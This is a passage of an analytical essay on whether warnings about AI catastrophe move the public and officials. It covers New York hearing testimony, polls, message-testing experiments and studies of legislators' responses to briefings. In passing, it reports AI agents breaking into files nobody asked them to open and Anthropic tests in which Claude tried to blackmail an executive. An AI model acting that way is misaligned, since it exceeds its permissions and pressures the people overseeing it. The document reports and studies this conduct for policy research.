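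The New York State Senate's hearing of 15 January 2026 provides the fullest set of examples. Senator Kristen Gonzalez held it to discuss her New York AI Act, a bill on AI used in decisions about such things as jobs, housing and health care. Gonzalez (2026), in *Hearing Report*, summarises the testimony of six panels:

- **Child welfare.** An audit found that a tool New York City used to pick out families for investigation relied on data more than ten years old and on factors that stood in for race and income. A union official said caseworkers had no formal way to resolve a disagreement with it.
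- **Hiring.** A workforce programme for low-income applicants used an AI system that learned that some of them had been late for work. It began to favour people who lived near the office and screened out much of Queens and the Bronx, where many of the intended applicants lived.
- **Surveillance at work.** Employers track broadband technicians by GPS and may discipline them for leaving a set route, even to use a bathroom. City parks staff described similar tracking.
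- **Benefits.** The same union official said the city was in no hurry to fill about 1,500 clerical vacancies in food assistance and Medicaid, because it expected AI to do the work.
- **Health care.** A hospital patient lost her opioid prescription, and then her doctor, after a database flagged her as a likely addict. It had mixed up her record with her dog's, whose medicines someone had entered under her name.

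These are mostly accounts by witnesses, and Gonzalez was not neutral, since the hearing was about her own bill. The official notice from the New York State Senate (2026) limited oral testimony to invited witnesses, but she did invite opponents, and their panel was the longest of the day. A legislator who hears about the dog also learns that a remedy would involve telling patients that a system has scored them and giving them someone to appeal to. Legislators are much less likely to leave a briefing on superintelligence with such a specific remedy.

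For small firms, the critics mainly worry about liability. A senator asked a director of Zillow, the property website, whether a landlord should be held responsible if another company's screening tool unlawfully rejects tenants. The director said yes, because the landlord chose to use it. An owner with three flats can therefore get into legal trouble over software that neither they nor their staff understand. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compared such owners to small restaurants, which can buy ingredients without testing them because a regulator has checked that the food isn't poisoned. On this view, small firms need safe suppliers and clear rules far more than they need warnings about catastrophic risk.

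### Laws written for mass casualties

*Testimony* (2026), written evidence to the same hearing, objects that New York's recent mass-casualty legislation covers only AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing, and only events that kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. None of the cases Gonzalez recorded comes close to these thresholds. *Testimony* proposes defining high-risk AI by what people use it for and whom it affects. A cheap program that decides who gets a flat would then count as high-risk.

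Small errors can also add up to a very large harm even if no single error reaches either threshold in such a law. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write AI policy in the Biden White House, told the senators that 98% accuracy sounds good, but that a system that accurate would be wrong about some 400,000 people if it judged everyone in New York State.

This argument supports a second law. The written evidence does not dispute the first, and states that crisis scenarios caused by AI "must be regulated". The gap it describes also exists in the other direction, because an audit that checks a hiring tool for racial bias would not reveal whether a more powerful system could evade a shutdown.

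Progress on the second law has been slow. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* (2025) records that the New York AI Act passed the Senate in June 2025 and died in the Assembly. It restarted in the Senate in January 2026 and reached the finance committee in May. Ordinary lobbying seems enough to explain the delay. At the January hearing, opponents talked about the cost of audits, vague definitions and the right of individuals to sue. If catastrophic risk had crowded the bill out, one would expect them to have said instead that the state had more urgent dangers to deal with. An auditor put a first-year review at $20,000 to $50,000, which Gonzalez thought reasonable for the riskiest uses, but industry witnesses said such costs would fall hardest on small organisations.

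### What the advocates reply

Advocates of warning councils can accept most of Finn's contract terms. Those terms include the power to refuse new features and suspend a product, which Alder Creek would need if its billing agent found an administrator's password. Finn's demand that companies prove a product harmless before the city uses it also closely resembles ControlAI's comparison with bridges and medicines. The two sides disagree over Finn's testimony that AI is "never acting on its own", because people and companies with agendas deploy it. An advocate might agree that those people and companies should answer for the harm. But the claim is harder to defend as a description of events after the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into files that nobody had asked it to open.

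Menin defends the city's interest in catastrophic risk on grounds that her critics partly share. In CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, she says that AI companies employ tens of thousands of people in New York and that, if the companies can speak about the threats their technology poses, they can come to City Hall and answer to residents. She extends the principle that a city should govern the firms it hosts to cover a danger the critics would leave out. She also told reporters that she hoped the council's bills would "spur action" by the federal government and other places, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. These arguments don't settle whether a city could enforce such bills.

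Her argument is good for New York but poor for most other places. Alder Creek hosts no AI developer and cannot summon one. The most it can do about superintelligence is appeal to the state legislature, so its council has to decide whether an appeal is worth an evening. An advocate would say that a short resolution takes little work and that higher governments sometimes listen to local ones. A critic would answer that the clerk's office has two employees, and that while they prepare the resolution, nobody reads the software contracts.

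Part of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could find out whether extinction warnings reduce the time officials give to hiring tools, and whether companies that issue the warnings get lighter rules. They could also learn more about how often AI agents exceed their instructions. The probability of a catastrophe is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it soon.

More research would not settle other disagreements, because they concern what local government is for. Two Alder Creek councillors might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One could conclude that a danger of that size concerns everyone and that elected officials at every level should say so. The other could hold that residents elected her to run the water supply and look after the people who depend on it, and that they have a member of Congress for the rest. Finn would also raise the issue of who gets to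 speak. The testimony to Philadelphia describes communities as the best experts on what they need, whereas an extinction briefing has to rely on specialists whose claims residents cannot check.

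## Do extinction messages raise concern and support among the public?

Researchers have mostly tested extinction messages on the public, and their results seem to conflict. When campaigners asked Americans to choose among messages about AI, extinction came last. But in a student's experiment on Americans, every article about extinction raised support for regulation, compared with reading no article.

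### A contest among 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to begin with harms close to people's everyday lives, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They recruited respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

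The survey used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. People often give every message high marks when they rate them one at a time, and this method forces them to choose.

The respondents answered 15,945 questions, so messages appeared 63,780 times, or about 3,540 times each. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A hypothetical message with 1,300 best picks and 600 worst picks would score about +0.20, and one with 600 best and 1,200 worst would score about −0.17. Because every question adds one best pick and one worst pick, the 18 messages' scores average about zero. Unless they all tie,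 some must be negative, even if people find every message compelling.

Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children came second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so that theme seemed to work whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or next to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it performed worst across all demographics.

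The middling score for weapons of mass destruction fits poorly with the theory that people shut out reminders of death, since such weapons are meant to kill on a huge scale. Familiarity may matter more, because most people have some idea of what a nuclear bomb does, while far fewer could say how an AI would end humanity.

A single badly chosen sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. One of the three mental-health messages told a very short story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that it pulled the theme well below average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. The extinction theme was also tested with three sentences, and a campaign group such as ControlAI might have written better ones. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than the wording, but acknowledge that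 they tested only a few of the possible messages.

The ranking also cannot show that any of the messages works better than no message. Suppose that 9 people in 100 would sign a petition after an extinction message and 12 would sign after a jobs message. If only 5 would have signed without a message, the extinction message nearly doubled the signatures. If 15 would have signed without one, both messages put people off. The jobs message ranks first in either case, and the test cannot distinguish between them because it didn't give respondents the option of no message. It also recorded only what people thought would move them, without asking them to sign anything.

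The researchers have a stake in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they are trying to build public pressure for AI rules. The test supported a strategy that they also defend on other grounds. But they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do worse, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

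### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna's survey experiment, run for a master's degree at Oxford in 2023 or 2024, did include a control group. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, three of which read an article about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

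Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is 27 people instead of 6. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating.

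She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher after each article than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to roughly 0.16 standard deviations.

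Frightened participants were also more likely to support regulation, so fear does not explain why the fearful article produced less support than the hopeful one. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation was more likely to work and found the article more credible. Johanna attributes the difference in support at least partly to those two beliefs.

The fearful article drew the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Hopeful feelings went with less support for a pause, which makes sense because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want one. A speaker who wants Alder Creek to ask for safety duties on developers might therefore choose a different article from one who wants a moratorium. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more willing to look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in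 the next six months.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which also studies communication about AI, pointed out that Johanna used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results.

### Whether fear needs a remedy beside it

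Psychologists who study health campaigns have long debated whether a frightening message works without a remedy. They use "efficacy" for two beliefs, that the remedy works and that the listener can carry it out. A smoker, for example, has to believe that quitting will prevent disease and that they can quit.

*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), which pooled the results of many experiments, found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people strong reason to believe they could protect themselves. When the message gave them little reason to believe this, strong fear produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger. A larger meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations, and had some effect even without advice on what to do.

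*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used a stricter standard, including only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then recorded what people did. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Fear alone may therefore change what people think but not what they do, though six experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

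The experiment on AI only partly fits this research. Support for regulation rose with the belief that regulation would work, but the mixed article, which came closest to combining fear with a remedy, had no significant advantage over the other two. The hopeful article was also both more cheerful and more informative about solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of mood and information. To do that, a researcher would need a fearful article and a calm one, each written with and without a remedy.

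People may also believe that regulation works without believing they can help bring it about. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the terms of the health research, he perceives plenty of threat but almost no efficacy, so another warning is unlikely to make him act.

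If a speaker frightens the Alder Creek council with talk of extinction and then offers only the approval rule for shut-offs, a sharp councillor will notice that the rule addresses a different problem.

### An article about everyday harms

Campaigners who would rather talk about jobs and schools than extinction also need to know whether their message works better than saying nothing. An experiment from May 2024 provides some evidence, although it combined several harms instead of testing them separately. The researchers recruited 3,165 Americans from an online panel, matched to the census by age, race, education and region. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, another read a 426-word article about its benefits, and the control group read nothing more.

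The risk article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and warned of errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write. This made it closer to a local-consequence message than an extinction message, though it did not mention a specific town. The table shows how much each article shifted the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Statement or question | Risk article | Benefit article |
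|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | +0.21 | No significant change |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | No significant change |

People's expectations of AI changed almost four times as much as their support for regulation. The risk article also lowered general trust in science by 0.22 points, an unwelcome side effect for campaigners who rely on scientists' signatures.

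The survey's design may have inflated the differences. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The people who remained in the article groups may therefore have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group.

The length of a warning probably matters too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) tested a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one sentence gives a sceptical reader very little reason to believe it, and the losing messages in the 18-message test were also short.

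### Seven pages and an hour-long event

Few experiments have tested longer warnings about catastrophe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, but they mainly studied whether human-like language, such as "the model thinks", changes people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI with or without such language and found that it made little or no difference. A speaker in Alder Creek can probably say that the agent "decided" something without distorting the council's view of AI.

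Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Its seven or eight pages came from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The packet lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, but rose slightly among readers of the neutral articles. The questions about testing changed between the two surveys, so the comparison with the neutral readers is more reliable than the 0.32-point drop itself.

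The result for loss of control is harder to interpret. After the reading, Doomsday readers agreed slightly less, by 0.14 points, with statements that humans might lose control of AI. This doesn't show that the packet reassured them, because the statements after the reading were harder to accept than those before it. One of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions, and one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell more among readers of neutral articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, so the Doomsday readers ended up more worried by comparison. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison and count the result as inconclusive.

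They also report that Doomsday readers afterwards described a chatbot in more human terms. The evidence for this is weak by the researchers' own scale, but it is worth following up, because a warning that leaves people picturing a malicious machine raises their concern while making them understand the risk less well.

The longest warning was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that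 AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Most local officials know about as much about AI as the newcomers, but the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

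The event is weak evidence of how a talk would affect an ordinary audience. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, there was no control group, and Soares helped write the study of his own talk. Even before he spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a view may also feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous survey.

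### Why both results can be right

Best-worst scaling helps advocates choose between messages, while a control group shows whether a message is better than none. An extinction message can rank below other messages and still raise concern and support. Experiments with control groups suggest that extinction messages do raise both, at least for a short time after people read a full article. For example, Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe.

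Participants in these experiments also read very different material. In the October 2025 test, each message was a line or two of text competing with three others. Johanna's participants read an article explaining how a catastrophe might happen. Unlike a slogan, an article can answer the "How so?" that García Martínez expects after a bare claim of extinction. Extinction may therefore work poorly as a slogan but reasonably well as the subject of a longer explanation.

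Answers in national polls depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that prompted Theusch's interview, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People can rate both concerns highly when asked about each separately, but may well choose jobs if they have to pick one.

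None of these experiments compared how an extinction message, a jobs message and no message affect support for the same policy. Hoes and Gilardi came close, but they asked about risks rather than policies. An advocate who can send the public only one short message has some reason to make it about jobs or children. There is less reason to fear that mentioning extinction will put people off, since no experiment with a control group found that it lowered support for regulation.

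### Polls before and after the September warnings

All these experiments took place before September 2026, when employees of AI companies began to give the same warning in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, said that many colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low.

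The next day the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office had announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

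Most of the interviews behind the 68% figure probably took place before Coxon resigned, so it is unlikely to be mainly a response to him. Support had also been similarly high before. Surveys in 2023 found around 60% in favour of a pause on some AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe.

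Support falls sharply when a question offers a milder choice. In a Quinnipiac University survey published around the start of October and reported in El Balad's *استطلاع* ("Poll"), only 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, while 47% preferred to slow it down, 14% to continue at the current pace and 5% to speed up. Someone who would choose a slowdown may well say yes to a pause if the only alternative is to oppose the bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports, from a mid-September survey, that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. Before the warnings, most respondents in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban.

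After critics suggested that earlier questions in a YouGov survey had primed people to worry, YouGov moved or removed those questions and asked again whether AI might end the human race. The result was nearly the same. The level of concern seems fairly stable, but support for a particular remedy depends on which other options the pollster offers.

Two questions allow a rough comparison from before and after the September warnings.

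| View | Before September 2026 | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, around 1 October) |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (Economist/YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) |

The March figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the May figure from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Neither row shows a rise, and the second compares different pollsters, so it doesn't prove a fall. Neither question mentions extinction, and fear of it could have grown while people's expectations for their daily lives stayed the same. In the later Quinnipiac survey, 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether Coxon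 and his colleagues had raised that figure.

Even a clear rise would not have shown that the warnings caused it. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, lists other news from the same months, including break-ins by AI agents and OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its latest model. The experimenters assigned their messages at random because people who follow AI news differ from those who ignore it. That difference could distort the results even if pollsters interviewed the same people before and after a warning and compared those who heard it with those who did not.

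A poll about AI is also a poor measure of how much the subject matters to people. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Some 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not give AI that priority, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. An advocate may persuade people that the risk is real and still find that they care more about other issues, such as the price of groceries.

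The September warnings could change the experimental results in either direction. If most people have now heard that AI researchers fear extinction, a control group has in effect already received the message, and one more article would add less than it did for Johanna. But readers found her fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect. An employee who resigns in public may be easier to believe than an unfamiliar article, but nobody has yet tested an extinction message that quotes such an employee.

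## Do stories move legislators and mayors more than evidence does?

Unlike survey respondents, who read a message about AI once and move on, officials have to fit the subject in among bills, budgets and constituents' problems, and an aide often reads the message first. Researchers have therefore tested messages on officials themselves and recorded what they did with an email or a briefing instead of asking how worried they were.

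### A story, a fact sheet or an introduction

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on almost every state legislator in the United States. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a December webinar on AI policy. The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, combining three kinds of content with two frames.

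Some offices received an email with a story. Schiff and Schiff mention one about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Other offices received expert information with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails of each kind emphasized AI's economic and geopolitical importance, and others emphasized its social and ethical effects.

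The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices given a story and 28% higher among those given expert information. The difference is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. The ethical and economic frames did equally well among legislators of both parties.

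These are relative increases, so their practical effect depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) provide a rough guide in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*. They emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment, and 3.2% clicked the link to a policy brief. If the think tank's introduction had done equally well, 32 of every 1,000 offices would have responded to it, about 41 to expert information and about 43 to a story. If 100 in 1,000 had responded to the introduction, the other figures would be 128 and 134. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of ten per 1,000 between the story and the expert information, so a lead of two or six is weak evidence that stories work better.

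The control email may also make both messages look more effective than they are. A link to an organisation's website is less inviting than a link to something about AI, so part of the increase may only reflect offices' preference for information over an introduction. Knowing about that preference would still help a campaigner whose emails open with a paragraph about the campaign.

Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more to both stories and expert information, as did legislatures in states with less experience of AI policy. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. Schiff and Schiff call it a dilemma for anyone trying to inform legislators, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. A township has even less capacity than a part-time legislature, so its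 clerk may never read a fact sheet, however good it is.

### What a click leaves out

The child-maltreatment emails lost most of the remaining legislators at each step. Of every 1,000 who received the first one, 187 opened it, 32 clicked the link, and two or three asked to talk to the researcher. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (Bochon, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar drop in a pilot study in Canada's Northwest Territories. Researchers asked 20 policymakers to sign a public pledge to consider gender equity in their work. Seven clicked through to the website and none signed.

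A click also doesn't show what the reader concluded. A legislator who read about Robert Williams might have wanted to restrict facial recognition, while one who read about China might have wanted American companies to build AI faster. Both offices would count as engaged, but a campaigner who wants safety duties on developers would be pleased with only the first.

Neither story was about alignment failure. Police had already used the technology on Williams, and a state legislature could restrict it. A speaker warning about superintelligence can't point to a past victim or such a simple remedy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that legislators will open a story about AI, but weak evidence about how they would respond to one about superintelligence.

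Although the two frames did equally well, politicians who click on an ethical message may not respond when voters raise ethical concerns. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared almost five million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Public attention to AI tended to rise before congressional attention when people discussed AI generally or as an economic matter, but not when they discussed ethical concerns. The method can't prove that the public's tweets caused the politicians' tweets, and warnings about AI safety became prominent only after the study period.

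Local figures did little to get legislators' attention. Purtle and colleagues emailed some legislators national figures on child maltreatment and others figures for their own state. Of those sent national figures, 18.5% opened the first email, compared with 14.9% of those sent state figures, but the state figures had the higher opening rate in the second email. When the first email also gave the cost of maltreatment to the state's public services, 22.8% opened it, but the increase came only from Democrats and did not lead to more clicks.

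The study included 6,509 legislators, but the researchers assigned whole states to each version to stop colleagues in the same state from sharing different versions. They were in effect comparing 50 states, which made the comparison less precise. Once they allowed for this, the differences in opening rates were no longer statistically significant. Advocates therefore have no reason to expect that adding a state figure to an email about AI will make much difference by itself.

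### Whose story the official hears

Stories may work better when they are the sender's own. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which Penn State researchers emailed fact sheets on substance use to state and federal politicians who had already shown an interest in the subject. In two trials, politicians clicked on the fact sheet more often if the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, the emails contained someone else's story, which did not increase engagement and sometimes reduced it. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suggests that politicians may find such stories inauthentic.

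This seems to contradict the Schiffs' result, since the think tank was also telling other people's stories. But every Penn State email included a fact sheet, so those trials tested the effect of adding a story to the facts, whereas the Schiffs compared a story with expert information. Someone else's story may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a fact sheet but a poor addition to one. The subjects and recipients also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

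Hardly anyone who warns about loss of control can describe a serious case from experience. A clerk who has had to lock an AI agent out of a billing system could describe a minor one. An employee who leaves an AI company because of the risk can explain that decision first-hand, as Jacob Coxon did. A campaigner who tells the story of Dana Ruiz's weekend should say that it is invented.

The experiment most relevant to local officials is another reason for caution. In spring 2022, the Status of Women Council of the Northwest Territories invited 263 people to a ten-minute online briefing on gender and policy. They included mayors, chiefs, city councillors, territorial legislators and policy advisers. The council sent 133 of them an invitation that included the stories of two women. Four of these people attended (3.0%), compared with ten of the 130 who received no stories (7.7%).

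Bochon and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They call the result a small backfiring effect, but with only 14 people attending, a gap that large would arise fairly often by chance (p = 0.09). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation, so the groups differed mainly in who turned up. Floods also forced several communities to evacuate, two others held elections, and the affected officials happened to be in the group that received the stories.

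The reasons people gave for missing the briefing are more useful than the percentages. The council telephoned 47 of those who had not replied. The most common reason was that they had been busy at the suggested time and had not noticed that they could choose another. The stories had pushed that option further down the email. Some Yellowknife councillors relied on assistants who read their emails but could not accept invitations for them. A speaker who wants a council to attend a briefing on AI should put the choice of dates above the story and ask who manages the councillors' diaries.

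Stories can also divide legislators by party. Purtle and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which fictional stories about people affected by childcare policy increased support for the policy among Democratic legislators and reduced it among Republicans. An average for the whole legislature could hide such a split.

### Briefings that won cosponsors

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether policy research changes legislators' public support for bills. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature, he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator received about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion.

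The outcome was whether legislators then cosponsored a bill, meaning they formally added their names to it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that just under 10% of legislators cosponsored a typical veterans' bill, and that a briefing raised the figure by about five percentage points. Zelizer describes this as one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. Nearly two of the 20 would have signed anyway, so without a control group he might have claimed credit for almost three. ControlAI reports that one in three politicians backed its campaign after a briefing, but it has no control group to compare that figure with.

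Legislators who cosponsor a bill commit to it publicly, but the bill can still fail. One of the bills would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a state scholarship because of their extra classes. The idea was popular, but it would have cost the state up to half a million dollars by Zelizer's rough estimate, and the bill failed.

The briefings also influenced legislators Zelizer had not briefed. Legislators shared offices in pairs, and their assistants talked all day in a common room. When he repeated the experiment in 2016, he used these pairs to measure whether briefing one legislator affected the other. Combining both years, he estimated that the effect on an office mate was about 60% as large as the direct effect. One well-informed member of a small council might similarly influence colleagues. However, Zelizer warns that the effect would probably be much smaller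 on contested issues, because legislators know more about those and already have a position.

In the 2016 experiment, Camp and colleagues also tested whether the messenger mattered. A staff member of the veterans' caucus briefed some of 81 legislators, and a citizen advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew the members well and interviewed some of them on his local television show. His briefings made no detectable difference. Support was four points higher among legislators assigned to the staff member. The researchers conclude that non-partisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

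That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The estimate for the staff member has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of two points to a rise of ten. His lead looked much larger in the raw figures, partly because he happened to brief more legislators on two bills that were already popular. The positive result from 2015 makes a real effect more likely, but it doesn't prove that the advocate would have done worse in a larger test.

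In three further experiments in a Northeastern state between 2016 and 2018, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed research on student aid or building grants to randomly chosen legislators and asked them to support the programmes on Twitter. The research did not increase support in any of the experiments, and in the last one nobody in either group tweeted. Lobbying legislators in two successive years did not increase support either. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are still deciding what a bill should contain.

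The legislators in Zelizer's study had a bill in front of them, an estimate of its cost, and a group of people who would plainly benefit, and they could support the bill by adding their names. Warnings about catastrophic AI usually lack these things. If a speaker briefs state legislators on loss of control without bringing a bill, the legislators have to work out a response themselves, and Zelizer's results give no reason to think they would.

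### Evidence a mayor can use

The best evidence that research can change what local leaders do comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued large studies more than small ones.

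In another experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. This made their municipalities ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. The evidence changed policy, not just attention or stated support, but the researchers did not compare its effect with that of a story.

Reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap, a mayor can introduce them without anyone's permission, and earlier trials had measured how well they worked. Researchers cannot measure how much a safeguard reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there have been no catastrophes to count. They could measure something smaller, such as how often an AI billing agent takes an unauthorised step with and without an approval rule, and a mayor could reasonably adopt the rule on that evidence.

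Cities often fail to act even on evidence they have collected themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 US cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their letters and other messages. The cities adopted a tested change in 27% of cases, and stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message being tested. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages, compared with 12% when the trial had introduced a new one. The researchers attribute this mainly to inertia, because a change to an existing routine tends to survive after the trial ends.

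Alder Creek's council is therefore more likely to keep its approval rule if the clerk adds a line to a form she already signs than if the council creates an AI committee. The appeal to the state legislature is harder to attach to a routine, but many US cities adopt a yearly list of requests to their state government. Adding a sentence about safety duties for AI developers to that list would be easier than running a separate campaign. Knowing when the council drafts the list might help more than having better evidence of the danger.

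### How AI policy becomes partisan

A message that interests both parties can still lead to a law that only one supports. Jacobson and colleagues, whose survey of state legislators followed up the Schiffs' email experiment, also studied the passage of laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how supporters define the problem, which policy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area people associate it with.

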